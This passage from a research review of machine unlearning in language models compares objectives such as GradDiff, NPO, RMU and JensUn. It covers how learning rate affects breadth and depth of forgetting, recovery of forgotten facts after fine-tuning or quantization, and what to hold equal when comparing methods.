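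Jin and colleagues also used the automatic learning rate with the rival methods. For GradDiff with $c=0.9$, it lowered memorization from 0.81 to 0.20 and retained performance from 0.99 to 0.42, so the same objective and weights produced much stronger unlearning. Without the automatic rate, NGDiff scored 0.02 on memorization and 0.61 on retained performance on Phi-1.5, while GradDiff with equal weights scored 0.03 and 0.31. NGDiff retained about twice as much performance with almost equal forgetting, so its gradient balancing seems to contribute something that the learning rate does not.

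Some methods work with a wide range of loss weights. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) made models forget everything outside a chosen field, such as medicine, by training them toward uniform predictions on text they had generated. Both forgetting and retained performance stayed stable across a wide range of relative weights on the forget and retain terms. This is probably because the forget term has a minimum, reached when predictions are uniform, and training ran for 10,000 steps, long enough to get close to it. The method also doesn't have to preserve knowledge closely related to what it removes, which is much of what makes ordinary unlearning difficult.

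Jin and colleagues' most informative results on breadth of forgetting come from BBC news articles. They tested whether the unlearned model could continue an article word for word and whether it could answer questions about the content, a held-out format. On Llama-2-7B, GradDiff with equal weights and NGDiff both cut the score for continuing articles word for word from 0.56 to about 0.04. The score on questions fell from 0.76 to 0.29 with GradDiff and to 0.46 with NGDiff, so forgetting spread further under GradDiff. But GradDiff also cut the score on retained questions from 0.65 to 0.28, while NGDiff still scored 0.56.

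## How breadth of forgetting changes as an objective is pushed harder

GradDiff spread forgetting further than NGDiff on the news articles, but either its objective or its greater strength could explain the difference. A cleaner test keeps the objective fixed and raises only the learning rate or a loss weight. If greater strength broadens forgetting, the model should recall fewer facts under held-out phrasings as that setting rises, and it should also lose some of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

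### Sweeps on historical facts

Singh and colleagues published such sweeps for their 100 historical facts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 60 passes on one wording of each question, then asked each question in 15 new wordings. They tried each wording alone and after three question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. They counted a fact as recoverable if any attempt succeeded.

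| Objective | Learning rate (millionths) | Recoverable facts | Retained accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76% | 52.6% | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 5 | 42% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
| GradDiff | 10 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.21 |
| Refusal training with KL retain term | 1 | 66% | 48.1% | 0.42 |
| Refusal training with KL retain term | 3 | 1% | 22.1% | 0.35 |
| NPO | 7 | 11% | 24.8% | 0.15 |
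| NPO | 10 | 1% | 14.9% | 0.11 |
| SimNPO | 20 | 29% | 70.2% | 0.12 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 8% | 55.4% | 0.01 |
| RMU | 10 | 35% | 51.1% | 0.39 |
| RMU | 20 | 19% | 51.8% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 70 | 12% | 46.9% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 100 | 14% | 41.1% | 0.20 |
| JensUn | 9 | 1% | 44.8% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 10 | 0% | 49.2% | 0.48 |

Raising the learning rate broadened forgetting for most of these objectives. GradDiff fell from 42% to 0% when its rate doubled, and refusal training fell from 66% to 1% when its rate tripled. RMU's forgetting broadened most with the first doubling and then leveled off. JensUn's two rates are too close together to show a trend.

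At the higher rate, refusal training lost more than half of its retained accuracy, while GradDiff's further losses were small because it had already done most of its damage at the lower rate. The win rate measures that damage better here, because the retain test only rewords questions used in training, which lets GradDiff and SimNPO outscore the original model.

A stronger run also removes more facts from direct questions, so these scores mix two effects. Shorter runs help separate them. After 5 passes, the extra wordings and contexts raised RMU's score by 43 points over a single standard question. After 60 passes, RMU's worst-case score was at most 35% at every rate, so the gap between the standard question and the worst case must have shrunk.

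More varied training questions did not make forgetting broader. Singh and colleagues compared 60 passes over one wording with 10 passes over six wordings, so the number of training examples was the same. NPO left 3% of the facts recoverable after training on one wording and 6% after training on six, while SimNPO left 29% and 32%. Varied wording did reduce NPO's damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, with accuracy on new retain questions at 44.8% after training on six wordings and only 14.1% after training on one.

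The same settings can also affect one model more strongly than another. With settings chosen for Llama, RMU left 12% of the facts recoverable in Llama and lowered its MMLU score by 10 points. With the same settings in Phi-3 Mini, a model of similar size, RMU left 43% recoverable and lowered MMLU by less than one point.

Changing the loss weights had a less regular effect. JensUn still forgot almost every fact as its retain weight rose from 0.5 to 2, but raising the weight to 3 increased the recoverable share from 2% to 38%, while retained accuracy changed by only half a point. RMU's recoverable share stayed between 18% and 25% across all the weights tried. A comparison at one pair of weights could therefore show JensUn forgetting either more or fewer facts than RMU.

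### Famous people

Singh and colleagues also removed knowledge of 10 famous people from Phi-3 Mini, using the RWKU benchmark. RWKU's retain questions do not appear in the training data, so retained accuracy is more informative here. The table gives results for ordinary questions, with the worst case taken over several wordings.

| Objective | Learning rate (millionths) | Recoverable answers | Retained accuracy |
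|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 78.6% | 60.8% |
| GradDiff | 0.6 | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| GradDiff | 1 | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| NPO | 2 | 72.5% | 54.0% |
| NPO | 5 | 66.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO | 10 | 50.4% | 38.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.2 | 68.7% | 51.6% |
| SimNPO | 8 | 51.9% | 46.8% |
| SimNPO | 10 | 42.7% | 45.6% |
| JensUn | 0.6 | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| JensUn | 0.8 | 6.1% | 42.4% |
| JensUn | 2 | 3.2% | 35.2% |

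Within each objective, higher rates again led to broader forgetting and generally to lower retained accuracy. Between objectives, the amount of forgetting differed greatly even at similar retained accuracy. NPO at its highest rate retained about as much as JensUn at its lowest, but left 50.4% of the answers recoverable, compared with 6.9% for JensUn. Part of this gap may come from the data, because NPO used the benchmark's retain templates while JensUn used passages about 10 other people.

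SimNPO and JensUn are easier to compare because they used the same retain passages. At their selected learning rates, 10 and 0.8 millionths respectively, their retained accuracy differed by only three points, but SimNPO's recoverable share was 37 points higher. A slightly higher rate might have closed much of that gap, because SimNPO's last increase in learning rate cut the recoverable share by nine points and retained accuracy by only about one. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the same increase cut the recoverable share by five points and retained accuracy by four, and SimNPO still left 54% recoverable against JensUn's 16%. That gap would be harder to close by raising the learning rate.

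Extra passes helped some objectives more than others. When passes doubled from 5 to 10, GradDiff's recoverable share fell from 22.1% to 9.2%, but NPO's rose slightly, from 50.4% to 52.7%. NPO's fading gradient would produce this kind of stall.

### The Challenger sweep

Peleg and colleagues swept the learning rates of 10 methods on the 25 Challenger facts, training on SUITE, whose training set contains direct and reversed questions. The test also includes indirect questions, which the model never saw in training. The share of recoverable facts below is the worst case over all three forms, including their paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank versions. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

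| Objective | Learning rate (millionths) | Recoverable facts | Retained accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 51.1% | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.3 | 40% | 45.8% | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.5 | 0% | 41.4% | 0.48 |
| GradDiff | 1 | 0% | 39.7% | 0.43 |
| JensUn | 2 | 96% | 49.5% | 0.46 |
| JensUn | 4 | 0% | 46.3% | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 8 | 4% | 47.2% | 0.45 |
| NPO | 5 | 44% | 34.6% | 0.45 |
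| NPO | 10 | 16% | 30.2% | 0.32 |
| NPO | 20 | 4% | 29.4% | 0.09 |
| PDU | 1 | 100% | 49.8% | 0.49 |
| PDU | 3 | 36% | 46.8% | 0.40 |
| PDU | 8 | 16% | 40.6% | 0.18 |
| SimNPO | 7 | 84% | 44.2% | 0.36 |
| SimNPO | 30 | 68% | 32.3% | 0.18 |
| RMU | 30 | 96% | 50.5% | 0.47 |
| RMU | 100 | 96% | 47.8% | 0.37 |
| RMU | 300 | 76% | 18.8% | 0.04 |

A poor learning rate can make a comparison of unlearning objectives very misleading, as JensUn's results show. At a learning rate of 2 millionths, JensUn left 96% of the facts recoverable, the same share as RMU at 30 millionths. Doubling JensUn's rate left none recoverable and lowered retained accuracy by about three points. Anyone who tested JensUn only at the lower rate would have concluded that its forgetting was narrow.

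RMU responded differently. A tenfold increase in its learning rate lowered the recoverable share only from 96% to 76%. By then RMU had wrecked the model, whose MMLU score of 23.5% was slightly below random guessing. This is the strongest evidence so far that pushing an objective harder can't always broaden forgetting. But Peleg and colleagues varied only RMU's learning rate and retain weight. They fixed the steering coefficient and the layer, which also affect how hard RMU pushes, so better choices of these might still have broadened its forgetting.

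The objectives also differ in how many facts they leave recoverable at similar retained accuracy. GradDiff, JensUn, PDU and RMU each have a run with retained accuracy between 45.8% and 47.8%. In those runs, GradDiff left 40% of the facts recoverable, JensUn none, PDU 36% and RMU 96%. Each figure comes from one run on one topic, and JensUn's retained accuracy varied by a couple of points between neighboring learning rates. Noise of that size could reorder GradDiff and PDU, but it could hardly explain the gap between JensUn and RMU.

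Results from tuning NPO's retain weight complicate the link between loss of retained accuracy and breadth of forgetting. With the learning rate fixed at 8 × 10⁻⁶, raising the weight from 0.5 to 3 more than doubled retained accuracy, from 17.8% to 39.8%. The recoverable share also fell, from 20% to 12%, so most of the damage at the lower weight was unnecessary.

Pushing harder can make forgetting narrower. On Ministral, another 3-billion-parameter model, raising NPO's learning rate from 1 to 2 millionths increased the recoverable share from 20% to 40% and lowered retained accuracy from 50.8% to 44.2%. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, raising it from 5 to 8 millionths increased the recoverable share from 4% to 32%. These reversals may be noise, since the test used only 25 facts, but they mean a higher learning rate doesn't guarantee a stronger result.

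A larger experiment fits the strength account better. Peleg and colleagues removed four topics, each with 25 facts, from three models, either one topic after another or all together. For NPO and PDU, removing the topics one by one left fewer facts recoverable in every model and also did more damage to retained accuracy. The contrast was greatest on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Order of removal | Recoverable facts | Retained accuracy |
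|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 89% | 52.0% |
| NPO | One by one | 5% | 30.4% |
| NPO | All together | 43% | 49.0% |
| PDU | One by one | 3% | 29.5% |
| PDU | All together | 38% | 50.7% |

On this model, JensUn left only 2% and 4% of facts recoverable in the two orders, with retained accuracy above 51% in both. GradDiff was an exception to the pattern, leaving 61% recoverable when it removed topics one by one and 53% when it removed them together.

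### Narrower training data

The Challenger results in the opening section came from LKF\*, a data set that Peleg and colleagues built to resemble the earlier benchmark of historical facts. LKF\* has 400 forget examples, made up of the 25 direct questions and 15 variants of each, and 375 retain examples about other space missions. SUITE has 450 forget examples and 450 retain examples. Its retain examples include questions about the shuttle itself and questions that copy the sentence pattern of a forget question.

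The next table compares the two training sets under the same SUITE test. Each cell gives the share of facts that are recoverable, followed by retained accuracy. Before unlearning, these were 100% and 51.1%. Learning rates are again in millionths. JensUn++ is a revised version of JensUn.

| Method | LKF\*: learning rate | LKF\*: result | SUITE: learning rate | SUITE: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
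| GradDiff | 5 | 16% / 23.8% | 0.5 | 4% / 45.2% |
| JensUn | 3 | 12% / 45.7% | 5 | 0% / 49.1% |
| NPO | 9 | 96% / 40.8% | 8 | 12% / 39.8% |
| PDU | 5 | 92% / 39.5% | 3 | 36% / 46.8% |
| RMU | 30 | 100% / 46.9% | 30 | 100% / 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 5 | 4% / 47.1% | 3 | 0% / 50.5% |

Unlearning strength could explain GradDiff's broad forgetting on LKF\*, which came with by far the largest loss of retained accuracy. Its learning rate may have been too high. At the only lower rate Peleg and colleagues tried, 3 × 10⁻⁶, GradDiff already removed 96% of the facts, as measured by direct questions.

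JensUn and RMU had nearly equal retained accuracy, so the gap between them is harder to explain that way. Given the sweep on SUITE, a higher learning rate probably would not have helped RMU, although nobody ran that sweep on LKF\*.

RMU's outputs suggest that this is because it learned to react to the capitalized name "Challenger", which is missing from reversed and indirect questions about the disaster. Peleg and colleagues asked the LKF\* models 10 harmless questions containing the word, such as which carmaker sells a muscle car of that name. RMU produced gibberish for all 10. When they wrote the word in lower case, it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. Pushing RMU harder would then garble its answers to questions containing the name more thoroughly without affecting its answers to the others. JensUn also overreacted, including "No" in 6 of its 10 answers, so part of its breadth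 may come from refusing too readily.

Even with SUITE, which trains directly on reversed questions, RMU left 96% of the facts recoverable by reversed questions and 68% by direct or indirect ones. This may be because RMU's layer or coefficient is unsuitable, or because its objective is a poor match for short factual questions.

Peleg and colleagues retuned the settings for each data set, which adds a separate confound to comparisons between data sets. From LKF\* to SUITE, GradDiff's learning rate fell tenfold, from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁷, and its weights changed from equal to two-to-one in favor of the retain term. Even the highest rate in its SUITE sweep, 10⁻⁶, was well below the lowest one tried on LKF\*. The increase in GradDiff's retained accuracy from 23.8% to 45.2% therefore can't be credited to better data alone.

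The check is much cleaner for NPO, which ran with equal weights at a learning rate of 9 millionths on LKF\* and 8 millionths in one run of the SUITE sweep. The SUITE run left 16% of the facts recoverable, compared with 96% on LKF\*, so richer data explains most of the improvement. It also reduced retained accuracy to 33.1%, and tripling the retain weight brought it back to 39.8%. For RMU, the closest pair of runs used identical learning rates and weights, and left 100% of the facts recoverable on LKF\* and 96% on SUITE.

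How the training code arranges the examples also matters. In SUITE, each forget question is paired with a retain question of the same form, so the model must tell them apart by content. When Peleg and colleagues removed this pairing and kept each method's settings fixed, the recoverable share rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff, from 36% to 72% for PDU, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 0% to 12% for JensUn. Retained accuracy changed by at most about three points. Some published gaps between objectives are no larger than these effects of pairing.

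### Changing one part of a loss

JensUn++ allows a test that whole methods do not, because Peleg and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. It keeps JensUn's divergence but teaches a fuller refusal, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In half of the training examples, on average, the refusal follows a fragment of the original answer, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to reveal the fact. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss at each step:

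$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_F\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_F+\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_F\|+\epsilon}$$

Here $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's raw scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks the forget loss when $g_F$ is much larger than $g_R$, as happens early in training, and enlarges it later. NGDiff also adjusts the balance between the two losses during training.

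| Version of JensUn++ | Learning rate (millionths) | Recoverable facts | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 0% | 50.5% |
| Without answer fragments | 3 | 48% | 50.6% |
| Without rescaling | 40 | 0% | 49.8% |

The rescaling behaves like a change in strength. Without it, JensUn++ did not forget the facts at the usual learning rate. Raising the learning rate to about 13 times the usual value and increasing the forget weight restored complete forgetting and lowered retained accuracy by less than a point.

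The answer fragments seem to do something else. Removing them made half of the facts recoverable without changing retained accuracy. Peleg and colleagues report that the training loss still dropped below one millionth, so longer training could hardly have pushed the model much further. This is difficult to reconcile with the strong version of the strength hypothesis. However, the fragments change the training text as well as the loss, so a skeptic could attribute their effect to better training data. The test also covers only one learning rate for the version without fragments.

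### Depth across 150 models

A model may fail to give an answer even though its activations still contain the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure how much of this knowledge remains. Activation patching copies the activations at one layer of one model into another model and records how the output changes.

They start with a model that knows all the TOFU authors and copy in activations from a model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. If layer $l$ carries the fact, the log-probability of the answer falls by some amount $D_l^{\text{ret}}$. They then copy in activations from the unlearned model and measure the new fall, $D_l^{\text{unl}}$. The depth score for a fact is

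$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}}\cdot\text{clip}\left(D_l^{\text{unl}}/D_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

where the sum covers layers with $D_l^{\text{ret}}$ above 0.05, and "clip" limits the ratio to values between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 that the unlearned model carries no more of it than a model that never learned it. As a check, they scored a model whose training data lacked half of the authors in question, and it came out at 0.50.

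Depth is only an indirect sign of breadth, because the test uses the original question and answer. It is still useful, because another phrasing might bring out a fact that remains in the middle layers.

Lee, Kim and Jo trained 150 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with eight methods. They ran most methods at three learning rates (1e-5, 2e-5 and 5e-5), with three retain weights and either 5 or 10 epochs. This design could show whether depth varies more within a method or between methods, but the paper reports scores for only some of the runs. In each method's run with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and utility, depth was 0.25 for refusal training, 0.52 for GradDiff, 0.62 for NPO, 0.67 for RMU, 0.74 for SimNPO and 0.82 for AltPO, which trains the model toward plausible wrong answers.

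Those differences depend partly on how the run was chosen. When Lee, Kim and Jo added depth to the selection score, they picked an NPO run with a learning rate of 5e-5 instead of 2e-5. Its depth was 0.20 higher, which put NPO level with AltPO. Changing this one setting therefore shifted NPO's depth by more than the earlier gap between NPO and SimNPO.

Refusal training is the exception. Its 18 runs covered the same learning rates, but depth ranged only from 0.04 to 0.25, and even the deepest run was far shallower than GradDiff's selected run. In one refusal-trained model, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.62 and every other type scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest this is because "I don't know" can deny a yes-or-no answer but has no connection to a name or a book title. On these figures, the learning rate can matter more than the choice between NPO and SimNPO, but plain refusal training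 stays shallow at every setting tested.

### Forgetting that does not last

Pushing an objective harder can also change how well forgetting lasts, even when breadth scores look the same. Singh and colleagues trained models to unlearn the historical facts for either 200 or 400 steps, then fine-tuned them on the retain set. Before fine-tuning, JensUn left 0% or 1% of the facts recoverable. Afterward, 23% were recoverable from the 200-step model but only 3% from the 400-step model. The extra steps did not help GradDiff, since fine-tuning brought back 53% of the facts in both cases.

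Quantization poses a similar threat without any new training. It saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a small number of values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if unlearning moves a weight by less than half the distance between neighboring values, the original and unlearned weights may well round to the same number. If that happens to enough weights, the rounded model behaves as if the unlearning had not happened.

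The learning rate matters here because it limits how far a weight can move. Suppose that a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.0125 apart. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001, 60 steps move a weight by roughly 0.0006 at most. A weight that moves that far from a random starting position has about a 5% chance of rounding to a different value. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the chance is 48%. With eight bits, the values are only 0.0008 apart, and the chance is about 77% even at the lower rate.

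*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that a larger learning rate helps prevent recovery of forgotten knowledge but can also damage the model. Its method tries to limit that damage by concentrating updates on the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirms the problem on a benchmark of BBC news articles. Unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. The researchers attribute this recovery to the shape of the loss around the unlearned model, where a small change in the weights is enough to bring the knowledge back.

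Their detailed scores also suggest that quantization reverses part of both the intended forgetting and the accidental damage to other knowledge. For NPO with a KL retain term, quantization raised the score on forgotten knowledge from 36.6 to 53.7 and the score on retained knowledge from 33.3 to 48.8. Gradient ascent without a retain term stayed at zero on both scores because it had already destroyed the model.

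Strong runs can survive quantization without such destruction. Singh and colleagues quantized their 400-step JensUn model to eight and to four bits, and neither version produced any of the historical facts under any wording. Among the models that Lee, Kim and Jo classed as deeply unlearned and still useful, 4-bit quantization hardly changed the depth score. A breadth score measured at full precision can therefore make a run with a low learning rate look better than it is, because its forgetting may disappear once the model is quantized for use.

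## What to hold equal when comparing objectives

Two runs can differ in unlearning strength because researchers chose different settings for them, or because the two objectives produce different strengths at the same settings. In the first case, strength is a confounder, which means it affects the outcome and varies with the objective but isn't caused by it. In the second, strength is a mediator, because the objective produces part of its effect on the outcome by changing strength.

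Strength is a confounder when researchers pick settings separately for each objective. Singh and colleagues, for example, fixed the forget weight and then tuned each method's learning rate and retain weight for its best tradeoff. When the settings are equal and the loss function itself makes one run unlearn more strongly, strength is a mediator instead. For example, gradient ascent unlearns faster than NPO because NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets.

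A published gap in how well two objectives generalize can come from differences in both unlearning strength and hyperparameter tuning. Suppose researchers use objectives A and B to unlearn 100 facts at several learning rates, and measure forget loss as the average prediction loss per token on the original answers.

| Run (invented figures) | Learning rate | Forget loss | Facts recoverable by paraphrase | Retained accuracy |
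|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.1 | 90 | 60% |
| A | 0.00001 | 3 | 40 | 57% |
| A | 0.00002 | 6 | 20 | 50% |
| B | 0.00001 | 1.5 | 70 | 59% |
| B | 0.00002 | 3 | 55 | 58% |
| B | 0.00004 | 6 | 30 | 57% |

A paper that ran A at 0.00002 and B at 0.00001 would report a gap of 50 facts, which splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{70-20}_{\text{published gap}}=\underbrace{70-55}_{\text{B's lower rate}}+\underbrace{55-40}_{\text{equal forget loss}}+\underbrace{40-20}_{\text{A's harder push}}$$

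A fair comparison should remove the 15-fact difference due to B's lower learning rate, which is a confound. The 20-fact difference due to A's stronger unlearning is a real effect of its objective, because anyone who replaced B's loss with A's and changed nothing else would see it. Matching the forget loss removes both differences.

Which gap matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what a new loss would do in existing code needs the 35-fact gap at equal learning rates. A researcher who wants to know whether A's formula makes forgetting generalize better at a given strength needs the 15-fact gap at equal forget loss. A company that can accept losing three points of retained accuracy should compare the two runs at 57%, where B does better, leaving 30 facts recoverable compared with A's 40.

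Matching on a mediator can widen a gap instead of shrinking it. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a study of education and breast cancer. Education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it in other ways, for a total increase of about 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective effect and raises the estimate to 13 points. Something similar could happen with NPO, which unlearns less strongly at equal settings and therefore forgets less broadly. If NPO also had an advantage in breadth at equal strength, the two effects would partly cancel at equal settings, and matching on strength would make that advantage look larger.

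This can happen even in a controlled experiment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that experimenters often distort their own estimates by adjusting for a variable the treatment may have changed. Adjustment is legitimate when the goal is to isolate the part of an effect that doesn't pass through that variable, but it needs further assumptions. In unlearning, the retain data can violate them. Better retain examples reduce the damage done at a given unlearning strength, so a method that has them can unlearn more strongly before it reaches the same retained accuracy. Its broader generalization would then come from the data.

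### Identical settings

Equal learning rates, steps and loss weights are the easiest control to apply, though it isn't always obvious what should count as equal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gave methods the same computational budget, which led to unequal numbers of passes through the forget set. Three methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, made 10 passes, while two others made only 5 because they also trained on extra facts to preserve utility.

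In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three objectives at what they call matched strength, which meant 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, whose further training had included reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They aimed to remove its skill in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability, while keeping its skill in other competition mathematics and in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The table shows how many problems the model solved.

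| Objective | Forget topics (of 150) | Retained topics (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 23 | 54 | 168 |
| SimNPO, β = 2.5 | 20 | 54 | 172 |

The objectives are practically tied. When Zhou and colleagues repeated a related gradient-ascent run with three random seeds, the number of forget problems solved varied between 37 and 41, so gaps of one to three problems are within the variation between seeds. The tie fits the idea that unlearning strength matters more than the loss function, although the experiment tested unlearning of a skill and included no held-out phrasings of facts.

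The tie may also depend on how early the runs stopped. Gradient ascent had lowered the log-probability of the worked solutions by only 0.143 per token. If the code averages log-probability over tokens, NPO's fading weight would still have been about 0.96 at that point, and NPO would have behaved almost exactly like gradient ascent. Their results could differ in a longer run.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, MAST, shows that equal settings don't guarantee equal strength. It uses the same objectives but updates only 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices and freezes everything else. It selects these matrices by a score that reflects how much the reinforcement learning changed each one. Zhou and colleagues swept the learning rate of gradient ascent with and without this restriction. Each table cell gives problems solved in the forget topics, the retained topics and GSM8K.

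| Learning rate (millionths) | All weights | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 / 77 / 188 | 45 / 77 / 188 |
| 3 | 42 / 80 / 184 | 41 / 79 / 188 |
| 5 | 22 / 56 / 172 | 37 / 76 / 190 |
| 7 | 0 / 7 / 13 | 37 / 78 / 185 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 71 / 182 |
| 15 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 58 |

How MAST compares with a full update, which lets all weights change, depends on the learning rate. At 3 millionths, the two give similar results. At 5 millionths, the full update causes far more forgetting but damages the model. At 7 millionths, the full update makes the model useless, while MAST leaves it working.

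On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, comparing MAST with the full update at the same learning rate would have hidden MAST's advantage. At 5e-6, MAST removed nothing, since the model solved 41 forget problems before unlearning and 45 afterward, while the full update cut the number to 33. At 8e-6, MAST cut it to 32, and the model still solved 57 retained problems and 176 GSM8K problems. The full update at 5e-6 produced almost the same forgetting, but the model solved only 46 retained problems and 143 GSM8K problems. MAST therefore keeps its advantage when the amount of forgetting is matched, but the advantage comes from the choice of weights to update, because both versions use the same objective.

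### Equal forget-set loss

Researchers can compute the forget loss for any method, even one that minimizes a different objective. Comparing two methods at the same forget loss shows which method's forgetting generalizes further when both have suppressed the trained answers equally.

However, some objectives can't raise the forget loss as high as others. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, MaxEnt stayed near the loss of random guessing while GradDiff went far past it, so matching them would require stopping GradDiff much earlier. Raising the loss beyond that of random guessing may remove no additional knowledge.

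The forget loss can even move in the wrong direction. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the full gradient-ascent update halved the number of forget problems the model solved, yet made the final answers about 2.7 times as likely per token when the model read them after the correct worked solution. The probability of the solution's tokens fell by only 13%. Someone who matched runs by the loss on final answers would conclude that this model had forgotten less than the original.

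### Equal utility loss

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, argue that raw scores are often not enough to rank methods. In their example, gradient ascent removes more of the target knowledge and NPO retains more of everything else, so the ranking depends on how much each goal matters. They propose equalizing performance on retained data before comparing what remains of the forget set. To equalize it, they mix the weights of the original and unlearned models, because they found that retuning often missed the desired level even after an intensive search. The collapse between 5 and 7 millionths in the MAST sweep illustrates how hard it can be to reach a chosen level by retuning.

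The result depends on which test measures utility. On MMLU, the mathematics model scored 38.1% before unlearning, 37.7% after MAST and 37.6% after the full update at the same rate, so the damage from the two runs looked nearly equal. But the MAST model solved one fewer retained problem than the original, while the fully updated model solved 21 fewer.

The loss of closely related knowledge is especially easy to miss, because it would hardly change the score on a general exam. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly.

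The same post led to an exchange about what to hold constant. A commenter was suspicious of a plot in which the loss on retained text rose sharply under one technique. The commenter argued that the model had become much more stupid by that point, and that well-chosen settings should have been able to keep the rise small. Sondej agreed that a lower learning rate for forgetting would have helped somewhat, but said it would also have made training much longer. The plot was meant to compare two techniques in a fast run with the same amount of retain training. Sondej suggested that the better claim might be that the new technique needed less computation to achieve the same unlearning within the same "disruption budget".

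Sondej was unsure whether to hold computation, disruption or the amount of unlearning constant when presenting results. When developing techniques, Sondej found it most useful to leave out retain training, unlearn up to a small disruption threshold and see which technique had unlearned the most. The follow-up paper, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), stopped every method at such a threshold. Equal disruption is usually the better choice for comparing breadth. Many unlearning runs take only minutes or hours, so extra computation matters little compared with lasting damage to a model that people will use.

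### Equal distance from the original model

Unlearning strength is a distance, so it seems natural to measure it directly. The usual measure is the KL divergence from the original model over the forget set.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning partly supports it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and looked for the best predictor of accidental loss of old skills. In a small image-recognition network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation, and runs from different training algorithms fell on the same curve. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and data sets, and some cases in which a larger divergence did not mean a larger loss.

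An older result is more discouraging about using KL divergence to compare objectives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared two ways to raise a language model's score on an automatic judge of quality: reinforcement learning, and sampling many responses and keeping the best. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a similar gain. They concluded that KL works well for comparing runs of one method, but that researchers shouldn't use it to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Changes irrelevant to the goal can increase the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior.

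A model that outputs gibberish and a model that politely refuses can have the same divergence from the original model on the forget set. For a memorized answer, this divergence nearly equals the forget loss, because the original model puts almost all its probability on the correct token. The divergence therefore keeps growing long after the answer has become less likely than a random guess.

Distance in the weights is an even poorer guide. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that a given movement of the weights changes a network's outputs more early in training than later. In the MAST experiment, the full update moved the weights by 0.747 and MAST moved them by 0.211, at the same learning rate and number of steps. Much of this gap may come from how many weights each could change. If every weight moves by about the same amount, total distance grows with the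 square root of the number of weights, so changing about 12 times as many weights would produce a gap this large.

Distance is more useful as a check after training. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot training, adjusted the learning rate so that every objective moved the robot's control policy at a similar pace, then measured how far each policy ended up from its starting point. The final distances were close, so they could not explain the differences in outcome. Papers on unlearning could report this distance alongside their breadth scores.

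### Objectives that tolerate harder pushing

The most serious objection to matching unlearning strength is that an objective may be better because it tolerates stronger unlearning. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes, and *Simplicity Prevails* likewise presents SimNPO's slow, controllable departure from the original model as an advantage. Running such objectives at the same strength as a less stable one would lose the benefit of their design.

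This is a good argument against matching the forget loss or the distance from the original model, but not against matching utility loss. When utility loss is matched, an objective that does less damage at a given strength can be applied more strongly, until it has done as much damage as its rival, and all the extra forgetting counts in its favor. In the MAST sweep, suppose that an unlearned model may lose at most three percentage points on the retained topics and on GSM8K. The highest tested learning rate within that limit is 3 millionths for the full update, which removes 3 of the 45 solved forget problems, and 10 millionths for MAST, which removes 17.

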